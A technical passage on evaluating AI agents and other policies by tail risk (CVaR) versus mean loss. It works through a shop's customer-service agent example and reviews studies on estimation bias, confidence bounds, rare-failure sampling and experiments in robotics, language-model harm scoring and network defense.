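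When the worst outcomes make the mean loss infinite, CVaR is infinite too, because it averages only those outcomes. One can avoid this by capping the losses or ignoring very small probabilities, but Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find serious problems whether or not one does so. If a theory lets a large enough prize justify any gamble, however unlikely the win, it runs into paradoxes like the St. Petersburg game. Theories that don't allow this tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. The shop can cap its losses at everything it has, since it can't lose more, but this cap leaves out harm to its customers beyond what it could pay.

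### Inconsistent choices over time

The easy requests also show how CVaR can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose half of all requests are easy and the shop can choose a policy before or after it sees the request. Before the shop sees the request, B has the lower CVaR at 5% (0.8 compared with 1.0). If the request is difficult, A has the lower CVaR (1.0 compared with 1.6). If it is easy, the choice makes no difference. The shop therefore plans to use B but switches to A whenever the request is difficult.

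If it judged its options from the start, the shop would even give up as much as 0.2 per request, or two minutes of work, to avoid learning whether a request is difficult. Using the mean avoids both changing plans and refusing free information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main objections to theories that reject independence.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares two common remedies. The first is to commit to the original plan by adjusting α along the way. In the shop, α would rise from 5% to 10% once a request proved difficult, and B would remain the better choice. The second is to calculate CVaR at each step from the CVaRs of the steps that follow. The shop would then choose A both before and after seeing the request. This nested version is consistent, but caution accumulates from step to step. In one of the paper's examples, using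 it means accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

Adjusting α is difficult when a computer has to find the best policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine a method that tracks the current α and uses it to choose each action. The method's step-by-step calculation can rate a policy as better than its true CVaR, which undermines researchers' hope that the method would produce one policy that was optimal for every starting α. Finding the true CVaR requires reweighting whole runs, and when a policy's actions depend on α, it may be impossible to break this reweighting into steps that lead to the same actions. The step-by-step calculation is always accurate for policies whose actions depend only on the current situation.

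Godbout and Durand also prove that the single policy researchers had hoped for, one that is optimal for every starting risk level, doesn't always exist. In their example, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same situation with the same adjusted α of 50%, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. Benyamine and colleagues show a related limit when transition probabilities are uncertain. Under some further conditions, the mean, the worst case and the best case are the only risk measures based solely on the probabilities of the outcomes that allow the usual step-by-step calculation.

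An evaluator who scores finished runs can avoid these errors by calculating CVaR from the total losses. The choice of α still matters before testing begins, because a policy trained to minimize CVaR at 5% may not be the best policy at 1%.

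## How many runs each metric needs

So far, we have assumed that the failure rates of policies A and B are known. A real shop would have to estimate them from test runs, and a rare failure may not occur in any of those runs. The probability that policy B deletes no records in 200 runs is 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 45%. The shop needs about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

### Sampling error

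Every run contributes to the mean. With n runs, the mean's standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. CVaR averages only the worst αn runs, which is ten out of 200 at α = 5%, and the other 190 only help to locate the cutoff, VaR. In large samples, the standard error of CVaR is about s/(α√n), where s is the standard deviation of the excess over VaR, with runs below VaR counted as zero. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves the underlying result that CVaR estimates are roughly normally distributed in large samples.

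If losses are normally distributed, the standard error of CVaR at α = 5% is about 2.5 times that of the mean, so the same precision takes about six times as many runs. According to *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021), the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) has a similar result for losses within known limits, where the probability of missing the true CVaR by a given amount shrinks exponentially with αn, and n is the number of runs. Standard bounds for the mean shrink exponentially with n.

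Ranking two policies can still take fewer runs with CVaR, because the gap between the policies may be larger too. The shop's policies differ by 0.02 in mean loss and by 0.6 in CVaR at 5%. If runs are independent, the chances of a wrong ranking are as follows:

| Runs of each policy | Mean wrongly favors A | CVaR at 5% wrongly favors B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 7% | under 1% |

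The shop would need about 33,000 runs of each policy with the mean, or about 14,000 with CVaR, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Few evaluators can do even 14,000 runs of each policy.

### Why estimates of CVaR run low

The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, puts the test runs into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in place of the true distribution:

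estimated CVaR = min over t of [ t + (1/(αn)) × sum of max(Lᵢ − t, 0) ]

For any cutoff t fixed in advance, the expression in brackets is correct on average. But the formula uses the cutoff that makes the expression smallest in this sample, so the result can't be higher than the expression's value at the true VaR. On average, the estimate is therefore either too low or correct. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that this error disappears as n grows.

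With 20 runs and α = 5%, for example, the CVaR estimate is the loss of the worst run. Policy A has an 88% chance of issuing at least one wrong refund in 20 runs, so its estimated CVaR averages 0.88, while the true value is 1. With 100 runs, the average rises to 0.99.

With 200 runs, the estimate for policy B has almost no bias, because a cutoff of 0 is the best choice in nearly every sample. The estimate is 0 in 45% of tests, 2 in 36%, and 4 or more in 19%. These average out to the true value of 1.6, but the shop's estimate from a single test will often be far from it.

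In finance, a bank that underestimates its risk holds too small a reserve. Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, show that plug-in estimates systematically understate risk in this sense, and derive corrections for several common cases. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) found in experiments that the understatement is worse with heavy tails and small samples, and proposed a correction based on the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data. This correction can't account for a failure that never occurred in that data. If none of B's 200 runs deleted a record, no sample drawn from them will contain a deletion.

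Retraining adds another source of error. Suppose the supplier retrains the agent every month, and half of the resulting versions issue a wrong refund in 20% of requests while the others never do. The CVaR at 5% is 1 for the bad versions and 0 for the good ones, or 0.5 on average. But across all months, 10% of requests end in a wrong refund, so the CVaR of the pooled requests is 1. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* calls this difference the "sample-risk premium". An evaluator who tests only one version can't detect this difference.

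### A confidence bound for CVaR

In 2019, Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published an upper confidence bound for CVaR. It requires a maximum possible loss b and an accepted probability δ that the bound fails. The evaluator calculates

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

and then replaces the lowest losses in the sample, up to a share ε of all runs, with b. The CVaR of this altered sample is the bound. This works because, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true share of runs above any given loss exceeds the share in the sample by no more than ε, for all losses at once.

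For the shop, b is 20 if nothing worse than a deleted record can happen. At δ = 5% and α = 5%, the bound for B is:

| Runs | Deleted records | Estimated CVaR | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 or more | varies | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.6 | 17.1 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

With fewer than about 600 runs, ε is larger than α, so the bound equals the maximum loss whatever the test results.

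An evaluator who can't name a maximum loss gets no upper bound, because any finite set of runs is compatible with a failure too rare to have occurred but large enough to matter. If the maximum loss b were 1,000, the bound after 1,000 runs would be about 776. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects an error in the original paper on this point. The upper bound depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest.

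*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes the 2019 bounds as the state of the art and derives them as a special case of a more general method. These bounds must hold for every distribution of losses up to b, so they are loose for a simple case like the shop's. If every failure of B causes a loss of 20, the shop only needs to bound the failure rate. Four deletions in 1,000 runs give a 95% upper limit of about 0.9% on that rate by the standard binomial method, and therefore an upper limit of 3.7 on CVaR instead of 17.1.

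### Zero failures in n runs

A test without failures also gives an upper limit. If a policy fails with probability p and runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with probability above 95%.

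Suppose a failure costs 1,000, which for the shop means about a month of an employee's working time. After a test without any such failure, the shop can conclude:

| Runs without failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Upper limit on mean loss | Upper limit on CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 2 |

These limits cover only the loss from this kind of failure. Policy A loses 0.10 per request on its wrong refunds, so the shop would need 30,000 clean runs to show that the loss from catastrophes is also at most 0.10 per request.

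Published tests are much smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, or 130 runs per model. A model that committed no catastrophic violations in those runs could still commit them in up to 2.3% of requests, and the true limit is higher because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing it this way would take three billion hours without such a failure.

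### Oversampling the dangerous cases

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose B deletes records only when two customers have the same name. This happens in 2% of requests, and B then deletes a record 20% of the time, which gives the usual 0.4%. The shop tests B on 200 requests, 100 of which involve customers with the same name. It can expect about 20 deletions. Such requests are 25 times as common in the test as in real use (50% instead of 2%), so each deletion counts as 1/25 of one:

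20 × (1/25) / 200 = 0.4%

The standard error is about a fifth of the 0.4% estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than 6,000 runs for the same precision. But the method depends on knowing which requests are likely to lead to deletions. The other requests are underrepresented by a factor of almost two, so a single deletion among them would count as 1.96 deletions and raise the estimate to about 1.4%.

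In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to harmful answers from language models. They first measured how rare such answers were by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

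The researchers then sampled from a modified version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the modified model can produce every answer the original can. It matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

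This method requires access to the model's weights. It also needs a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model's errors carry over into the estimate. Some of the estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with 10,000 direct samples. An estimate for one request also doesn't reliably predict the probability for others, because ordinary rewording sometimes changed it by several orders of magnitude.

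For that reason, Angell and colleagues also estimated the risk from requests they had not tested. If a share F of requests has a harm probability of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But both groups came from the same set, and requests from a shop's future customers may not resemble its test requests as closely.

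### Reaching the tail in steps

A small probability can also be written as a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive output in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They run 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the worst output, which sets a cutoff. They then vary these prompts, accept only variations whose output is at least as bad as the cutoff, and keep the worst 10% again. They repeat this until enough outputs reach the target.

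For extreme repetition by Qwen3-14B, this took three such steps, after which 41% of the outputs reached the target:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041

The procedure used 3,700 model outputs in total, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such cases. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the researchers could also test commercial models. With one set of random prompts, they estimated a 0.03% probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments).

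These probabilities apply to artificial prompts assembled from the vocabulary of another language model, not to real users' requests. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary lowered the estimate for extreme repetition by Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with direct sampling and found good agreement, but they have not validated the method for much rarer events.

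The method also needs a score that gets gradually worse as a run gets closer to disaster. B's losses jump from 0 to 20, so the worst 10% of its runs are mostly perfect runs, and their scores don't show which ones came close to a deletion. The shop could use the method only if it recorded near misses, such as how often the agent opened the wrong customer's record.

### Extrapolating from moderate losses

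Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from losses that are high but not yet extreme. The evaluator picks a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. Theory shows that, for a wide range of loss distributions, these excesses follow such a distribution approximately if u is high enough. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the resulting formula for CVaR:

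CVaR ≈ u + β/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (R^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

Here β is the scale of the excesses, ξ describes how heavy the tail is, and R is the share of runs above u, divided by α. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + β × (1 + ln R).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs lose more than 1, β is 1, and the evaluator wants CVaR at 0.1%, a tail that contains a single run. R is then 10%/0.1% = 100, and the result depends heavily on ξ:

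| ξ | CVaR at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 39 |

An estimate of ξ = 0.25 from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.125, so the data could hardly rule out 0 or 0.5. The formula's result looks precise, but the uncertainty about the tail remains as uncertainty about ξ.

The method also requires α to be smaller than the share of runs above u. ξ must be less than 1, since otherwise the expected loss is infinite, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin's way of fitting the distribution requires it to be less than 1/2. A higher threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer losses to fit. They choose the threshold with a series of statistical tests and use the plug-in estimate if no threshold passes. They warn that passing doesn't prove that the distribution is correct.

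They used the method to train policies that protect an investor against market movements. These policies lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained with the plug-in estimate, and behaved similarly under normal conditions. Market losses come in all sizes, so moderate losses give some information about extreme ones. But wrong refunds and deleted records have different causes, so extrapolating from A's refunds would predict only larger refunds, not deleted records.

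### Testing the steps that matter most

In some tests, the evaluator can restart a policy at a chosen point. For example, the shop could restart a conversation just after a tool returns an error and sample only the agent's next action. Bourigault and colleagues use this option in Tail-Influence Sampling, which allocates more of the samples to the steps that contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR.

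The evaluator first samples every step equally in a small pilot test and builds a provisional model of the whole workflow. From this model, the evaluator calculates how much a single sample at each step would change the estimated CVaR. The standard deviation of these changes is the step's influence, and the evaluator divides the remaining budget in proportion to it. If two steps have influences of 1 and 3, they get 25% and 75% of the N samples. The variance of the estimate is then 16/N, compared with 20/N for an equal split.

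The gain is much larger if the influence is concentrated. In one experiment, Bourigault and colleagues built workflows with ten steps and compared the mean squared error of several methods with that of an equal split, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Method | One step matters, 100 samples per step | One step matters, 400 | All matter equally, 100 | All matter equally, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
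| Tail-Influence Sampling | 0.22 | 0.16 | 5.42 | 4.30 |
| Anchored version | 0.37 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 1.52 |
| Complete runs | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

If all steps matter equally, the pilot uses up samples and its random errors make the division worse than an equal split. On CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid next to a cliff, the method's error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same budget, and 41% lower than when the budget was divided according to how often the agent visited each situation.

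Rare failures cause problems here too, because a small pilot can miss them, and the method then assigns too few samples to the step that needs them. When language models reviewed their answers to multiple-choice questions in six steps, the method's error was 1.38 times that of an equal split for Qwen3-4B and 1.77 times for GLM4-32B. The anchored version guards against this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy reaches each step. It had the lowest error for five of the six models in that test.

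On the financial questions, where failures were often rarer than the tail level and CVaR moved with the mean, a version based on influence on the mean did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. Bourigault and colleagues suggest using the anchored version if the influences on CVaR and on the mean differ enough in the pilot, and the mean-based version otherwise. This rule picked the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 cases.

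### Stopping a comparison early

Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance. If they instead check an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first significant result, they will report far too many false differences. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method for comparing robot policies that allows such checks. It works with any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit.

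N-SCORE keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies it by

1 + stake × (score of the new policy − score of the old policy)

The method uses earlier results to set the stake, which lies between 0 and 1. The total behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets on the new policy. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An evaluator who stops at 20 and declares the new policy better therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. With a stake of 0.5 and a constant lead of 0.4, the total grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

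Snyder and colleagues applied this to data from an earlier comparison of robot policies on five simulated tasks, which would have taken 2,000 runs with a fixed sample size. N-SCORE needed 598 runs using partial credit, while the best sequential method for pass/fail results needed 1,280. On real robots, the fixed sample size was 500 runs, N-SCORE needed 286, and the pass/fail method needed 376. Most of the reduction came from using partial credit, since an older sequential method called WSR needed only 604 and 260 runs when given the same scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage over WSR in a comparison of two learning algorithms across seven simulated tasks, where it needed 894 runs and WSR needed 1,758, mainly because one task had highly variable scores.

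N-SCORE assumes independent runs and compares means, not CVaRs, but part of its approach can be used for CVaR. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR is at most t plus 1/α times the mean excess over t, for any t. An evaluator who fixes t in advance can therefore test sequentially whether the mean excess is low enough to keep CVaR under a chosen limit. Showing that one policy has a lower CVaR than another would also require a lower bound on the other policy's CVaR.

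### When a few runs move the cutoff

CVaR has another weakness that larger samples don't always fix. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that a small change in the distribution moves VaR only slightly if enough losses lie close to VaR. But if almost none do, an arbitrarily small change can move VaR abruptly, regardless of the sample size.

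Suppose a policy deletes a record in 4.9% of runs and does nothing wrong in the rest. At α = 5%, its VaR is 0, but it would be 20 if the policy deleted a record in 5.1% of runs. CVaR would rise only from 19.6 to 20, because the runs that enter or leave the tail make up a tiny share of it. The jump in VaR mainly affects methods that use it as a cutoff, such as listing all runs beyond VaR in a report. It also affects Tail-Influence Sampling, whose guarantees hold only if the cutoff stays the same when probabilities change slightly.

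A single observation can reverse the choice between two policies even when CVaR changes smoothly. If B deletes two records in 1,000 runs, it has a CVaR of 0.8 and beats A, but a third deletion raises its CVaR to 1.2 and it loses. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a heavy-tailed example in which one option truly has the lower CVaR, yet adding or removing one observation can reverse the choice. The probability of drawing such a sample falls as n grows, but only as a power of n. Comparisons of means can also reverse when losses are heavy-tailed. In a test where B deletes four records and A issues 95 wrong refunds, B has the lower mean, but one more deletion would give A the lower mean.

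Mulumudi and colleagues propose making the estimate more stable by capping extreme losses, dividing the data into blocks and taking the median of the blocks' estimates. This protects against corrupted data, but in a safety test the extreme losses are often the ones that matter. If the shop divides 1,000 runs of B into 20 blocks of 50, the four deleted records fall into at most four blocks. At least 16 blocks contain none, so the median CVaR estimate is zero.

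### When the tail is out of reach

A failure that causes a loss of 1,000 and occurs once in 10,000 requests adds 0.1 to the mean loss, which is more than all of B's deleted records add, and 2 to CVaR at 5%. A test of 2,000 runs would miss it 82% of the time. Replacing the mean with CVaR wouldn't help then, because both would be calculated from the same runs without the failure. The shop should instead report the upper limit from the zero-failure rule, and not present a low CVaR as evidence of safety.

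The shop can also lower the maximum loss. If backups ensure that even the worst error causes a loss of no more than 20, then 2,000 clean runs limit the mean loss from such errors to 0.03 instead of 1.5, and CVaR at 5% to 0.6 instead of 30. This depends on the backups working, which the shop can test by deleting records on purpose. If no such safeguard exists, the shop can let the agent propose deletions and have an employee approve them. Each reviewed request then adds a run to the test at little risk, although collecting 30,000 runs would take two and a half years at 1,000 requests a month.

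## Experiments that compared policies on both metrics

Four experiments from 2026 give enough figures to compare rankings by the mean with rankings by CVaR. Pariente and Indelman tested planners for simulated robots and games, and Tetteh and Fleming tested robot policies that had to respect a cost limit. *SHARP* scores language models for socially harmful answers. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested policies that defend a simulated computer network. The table counts the pairs of policies that faced the same task, and the pairs in which the two metrics prefer different policies:

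| Experiment | Tail level | Pairs | Ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariente and Indelman | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Tetteh and Fleming, three methods on eight tasks | 10% | 24 | 6 |
| Silva | 10% | 78 | 7 |
| *SHARP* | 5% | 55 | 1 |

The mean and conditional value at risk rank most pairs of policies in the same order in all four experiments. The counts don't account for sampling error, so some of the reversals are probably ties. The counts also depend on how the researchers built their tests.

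### Dangers that cost nothing on average

In an experiment by Pariente and Indelman, a robot playing laser tag chases a target without knowing the exact state of the game. Two areas of the field are dangerous. Each step there has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 90, so the average effect is zero. A planner that maximizes its mean score therefore gains nothing by avoiding these areas.

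One such planner is POMCPOW, which keeps a set of guesses about the current state and looks ahead from them. Pariente and Indelman changed only how it calculates the cost of an action. Their cautious version averages the cost over the worst 10% of the guesses instead of over all of them. They ran each planner 500 times on each of four tasks:

| Task | Planner | Mean score | Average score in the worst 10% of runs |
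|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag | Standard | −1.0 ± 3.5 | −83.2 |
| | Cautious | −4.3 ± 0.5 | −11.5 |
| Pac-Man | Standard | −9.6 ± 2.0 | −67.6 |
| | Cautious | −14.5 ± 1.1 | −45.5 |
| Pushing an object | Standard | −12.2 ± 1.3 | −44.9 |
| | Cautious | −13.9 ± 0.5 | −22.4 |
| Navigation | Standard | −104.1 ± 15.3 | −451.9 |
| | Cautious | −23.3 ± 3.6 | −86.2 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. In laser tag, the standard planner has a better mean than the cautious one but a far worse tail. Its 3.3-point lead in the mean has a margin of about 3.5, so the two planners may have the same true mean. The tail figures, each an average of 50 runs, have no margins, which the researchers attribute to the figures' high variance. The planners' behavior suggests that the gap in the tail is real, since the standard planner spent about four steps per run in the dangerous areas and the cautious one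 spent almost none.

The reversal is clearer in Pac-Man, where each collision with a ghost has a 20% chance of losing 100 points. The cautious planner had fewer collisions, but its mean was 4.9 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so it must have lost more points elsewhere than it saved by avoiding ghosts.

However, a third version of POMCPOW did better than the other two on both metrics, with a mean of −6.3 and a tail average of −41.6. It applies CVaR to the situations the planner might face next rather than to its estimates of the current one. Someone who can use this version doesn't have to trade off the mean against the tail average, as they would when choosing between the other two.

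The metrics agree in the navigation task. Each obstacle carries a 10% chance of losing 400 points, an expected loss of 40 points, so avoiding obstacles improves both the mean and the conditional value at risk. The metrics disagree in laser tag because its designers set the expected loss to exactly zero. This shows that the mean can fail to reflect a danger, but not how often real dangers have an expected loss of zero.

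In the pushing task, caution lowered the success rate, which neither metric measures. The cautious planner had a tail average half as bad as the standard planner's, but it reached the goal in 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the standard planner. The object had to pass close to an obstacle, and the cautious planner often took a detour or gave up.

The researchers tuned every planner, including the standard one, to do well on the sum of the cautious step costs. A standard planner tuned for its mean score might have achieved a better mean. In the reported figures, the cautious planners have the best tail averages only for pushing, although the researchers write that they do in every environment. The third version of POMCPOW has the best tail average on the other three tasks, though its lead in laser tag is only 0.1 points.

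### Within the limit on average

Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated robots to keep their mean cost per run at or below 25, then tested each policy in 100 runs. They call a policy "tail-safe" if its CVaR at 10% is also no more than 25. Of the 21 results they report for navigation tasks, usually averages over three training runs, none is tail-safe and only three meet the limit on the mean:

| Method | Task | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Task score |
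|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Reaching goals | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| OQ-SAC | Pushing a box | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Pushing a box | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |

Some policies looked safe on average but were unsafe in the tail, though most failed both tests. The three in the table also did very little of their task. On the goal task, three other methods scored about 25, but their mean costs were around 50.

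For the OQ-SAC policy for pushing, the published CVaR is 10.2 times the mean. The highest ratio possible at this tail level is 10, so the excess is presumably due to rounding, and nearly all of the policy's cost comes from the worst tenth of runs. In one plotted example per task, the highest-cost navigation runs built up violations over much of the run, so a single brief mistake doesn't explain them.

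On a harder version of the goal task, CVaR reverses the whole ranking:

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Share of total cost in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 | 86% |
| OQ-SAC | 58 | 358 | 62% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 90 | 297 | 33% |

PPO-Lagrangian incurs more total cost but spreads it over more runs, much as policy A does in the shop. None of the three would meet the limit of 25. The evidence for their exact order is weak, because each policy's tail consists of ten runs and each method has only three training runs. The CVaRs of SAC-Lagrangian's three training runs have a standard deviation of 111.

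Counting the runs within the limit can also be misleading. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a separate policy for each number of hazards on the field. With two hazards, the policy stayed within the limit in 94% of runs but had a CVaR of 116. With one hazard, the figures were 90% and 41. The one-hazard policy broke the limit more often, but by much less.

### Harm scores for language models

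*SHARP* compares eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025 on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models rate each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. It combines the ratings into one harm score per answer and calculates the mean and the CVaR at 5%, which covers about 45 prompts.

They conclude that models with similar average risk can have very different tails, and point to these results:

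| Model | Mean harm | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |

Mistral-Large's mean is more than eight times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while its CVaR is only three and a half times as high. Across all eleven models, the two metrics rank only one pair differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 versus 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 versus 3.50). This reversal may be due to chance, because the researchers could not reliably separate a fifth of all pairs by CVaR, and most of those were close neighbors.

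The results are better evidence that the scale matters. If an answer has ratings h₁ to h₄ between 0 and 1, the combined harm is

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

H can't exceed 1, and several moderately high ratings are enough to bring it close. Ten of the eleven models have a CVaR of H between 0.962 and 0.998, so bad and very bad answers get almost the same score. To separate them, the researchers use −ln(1 − H), which has no upper limit. On this scale, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, as much as a rise from 0 to 0.9.

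The formula doesn't establish whether the last step toward 1 really does that much additional harm. The researchers describe both scores as meaningful mainly for ordering answers, not for measuring real harm. But an average also depends on how far apart the scores are. With CVaR, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks ahead of Qwen3-235B on the logarithmic scale and behind it on the bounded one. Changing the scale therefore reverses as many pairs here as changing from the mean to CVaR does.

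Automated judges rated the answers, which adds another uncertainty. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, although the judges saw the answers without the models' names. The ranking by tail risk was stable when the researchers left out judges, but they did not compare the ratings with human ones. A model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer, just as a robot can avoid violations by standing still.

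### When the score leaves out the catastrophe

The mean and CVaR can both favor a policy that has more catastrophes. The best example is Silva's experiment, which uses CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network in which five software agents cooperate against an attacker for 500 steps. The agents can inspect machines, remove malicious programs, block traffic between parts of the network, or restore a machine by reinstalling it, which removes the attacker but takes the machine offline.

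The simulator scores security. Silva separately counts three kinds of disruption and sets a budget for each: 50 restorations per episode, 20 changes to the traffic rules, and 10 restorations without a visible sign of an attack. An episode counts as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which Silva takes as a sign that the attacker has compromised many machines. The security score includes neither the budgets nor this threshold.

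MAPPO-GAT learned only to maximize the security score. C-MAPPO-GAT has a similar design, but its training also penalized disruption, and a safeguard steps in when a budget runs out. These are their results, along with those of four other policies:

| Policy | Episodes | Mean score | Average of the worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Restorations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 355 |
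| MAPPO-MLP | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 316 |
| Opp-IPPO | 100 | −4,648 | −7,015 | 0% | 321 |
| Random actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 426 |
| Doing nothing | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 15.5 |

MAPPO-GAT has the best tail average of the 13 policies in the main comparison. Its average score over its worst tenth of episodes is better than C-MAPPO-GAT's average over all episodes. Yet about 21 of MAPPO-GAT's 600 episodes were catastrophic, while C-MAPPO-GAT had none. MAPPO-GAT also exceeded the restoration budget in every episode, whereas C-MAPPO-GAT exceeded it in two of 600.

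CVaR could not detect these catastrophes because the security score hardly reflects them. CVaR sorts episodes by that score, so a catastrophic episode with a decent score may not be in the tail.

Adding a cost for each catastrophe would eventually reverse the ranking. The mean scores differ by 3,013, and MAPPO-GAT has a catastrophe in 3.5% of episodes, so the means would be equal at a cost of

3,013 / 0.035 ≈ 86,000

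For CVaR at 10%, a much lower cost is enough. If all the catastrophic episodes are already in the worst tenth, they make up 35% of it, and the tail averages differ by 3,830:

3,830 / 0.35 ≈ 11,000

If some of them are outside the tail, the figure is somewhat higher. MAPPO-GAT loses about 4,000 in an average episode. An evaluator who considers a catastrophe 20,000 points worse than the simulator does would therefore choose C-MAPPO-GAT by CVaR and MAPPO-GAT by the mean, although the two metrics agree when the loss doesn't include the catastrophe.

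The catastrophe rate is no better as the only metric. C-MAPPO-GAT and an agent that never acts both produced no catastrophes, but the inactive agent scored better on both the mean and the tail average and caused no disruption. On these figures, the inactive agent is the better choice. This weakens Silva's conclusion that budgets make a policy fit for use, because a policy that does little can easily stay within a budget.

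The result for doing nothing also casts doubt on the definition of a catastrophe, because an undefended network would probably suffer a serious attack at some point. Alerts record what the system detects, which may differ from the damage done. A better test would count the machines or services that the attacker took over.

Further runs showed the same contrast between the two main policies. Silva trained each method twice more, for 300 episodes each time. MAPPO-GAT had catastrophes in 6.3% of these episodes and C-MAPPO-GAT again had none, although MAPPO-GAT's tail average was still much better. If we treat all versions of C-MAPPO-GAT as one policy, its 1,200 episodes without a catastrophe imply a rate below about 0.25%, by the zero-failure rule. Opp-IPPO's 100 episodes are much weaker evidence because they are compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

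Silva also tested the policies on networks with unfamiliar layouts. MAPPO-GAT's mean score was −3,517, close to its −3,548 on familiar networks, but it still exceeded the restoration budget in every episode, so the stable mean did not mean that the disruption had stopped. C-MAPPO-GAT scored −7,286 and had no catastrophes or budget violations in 120 episodes.

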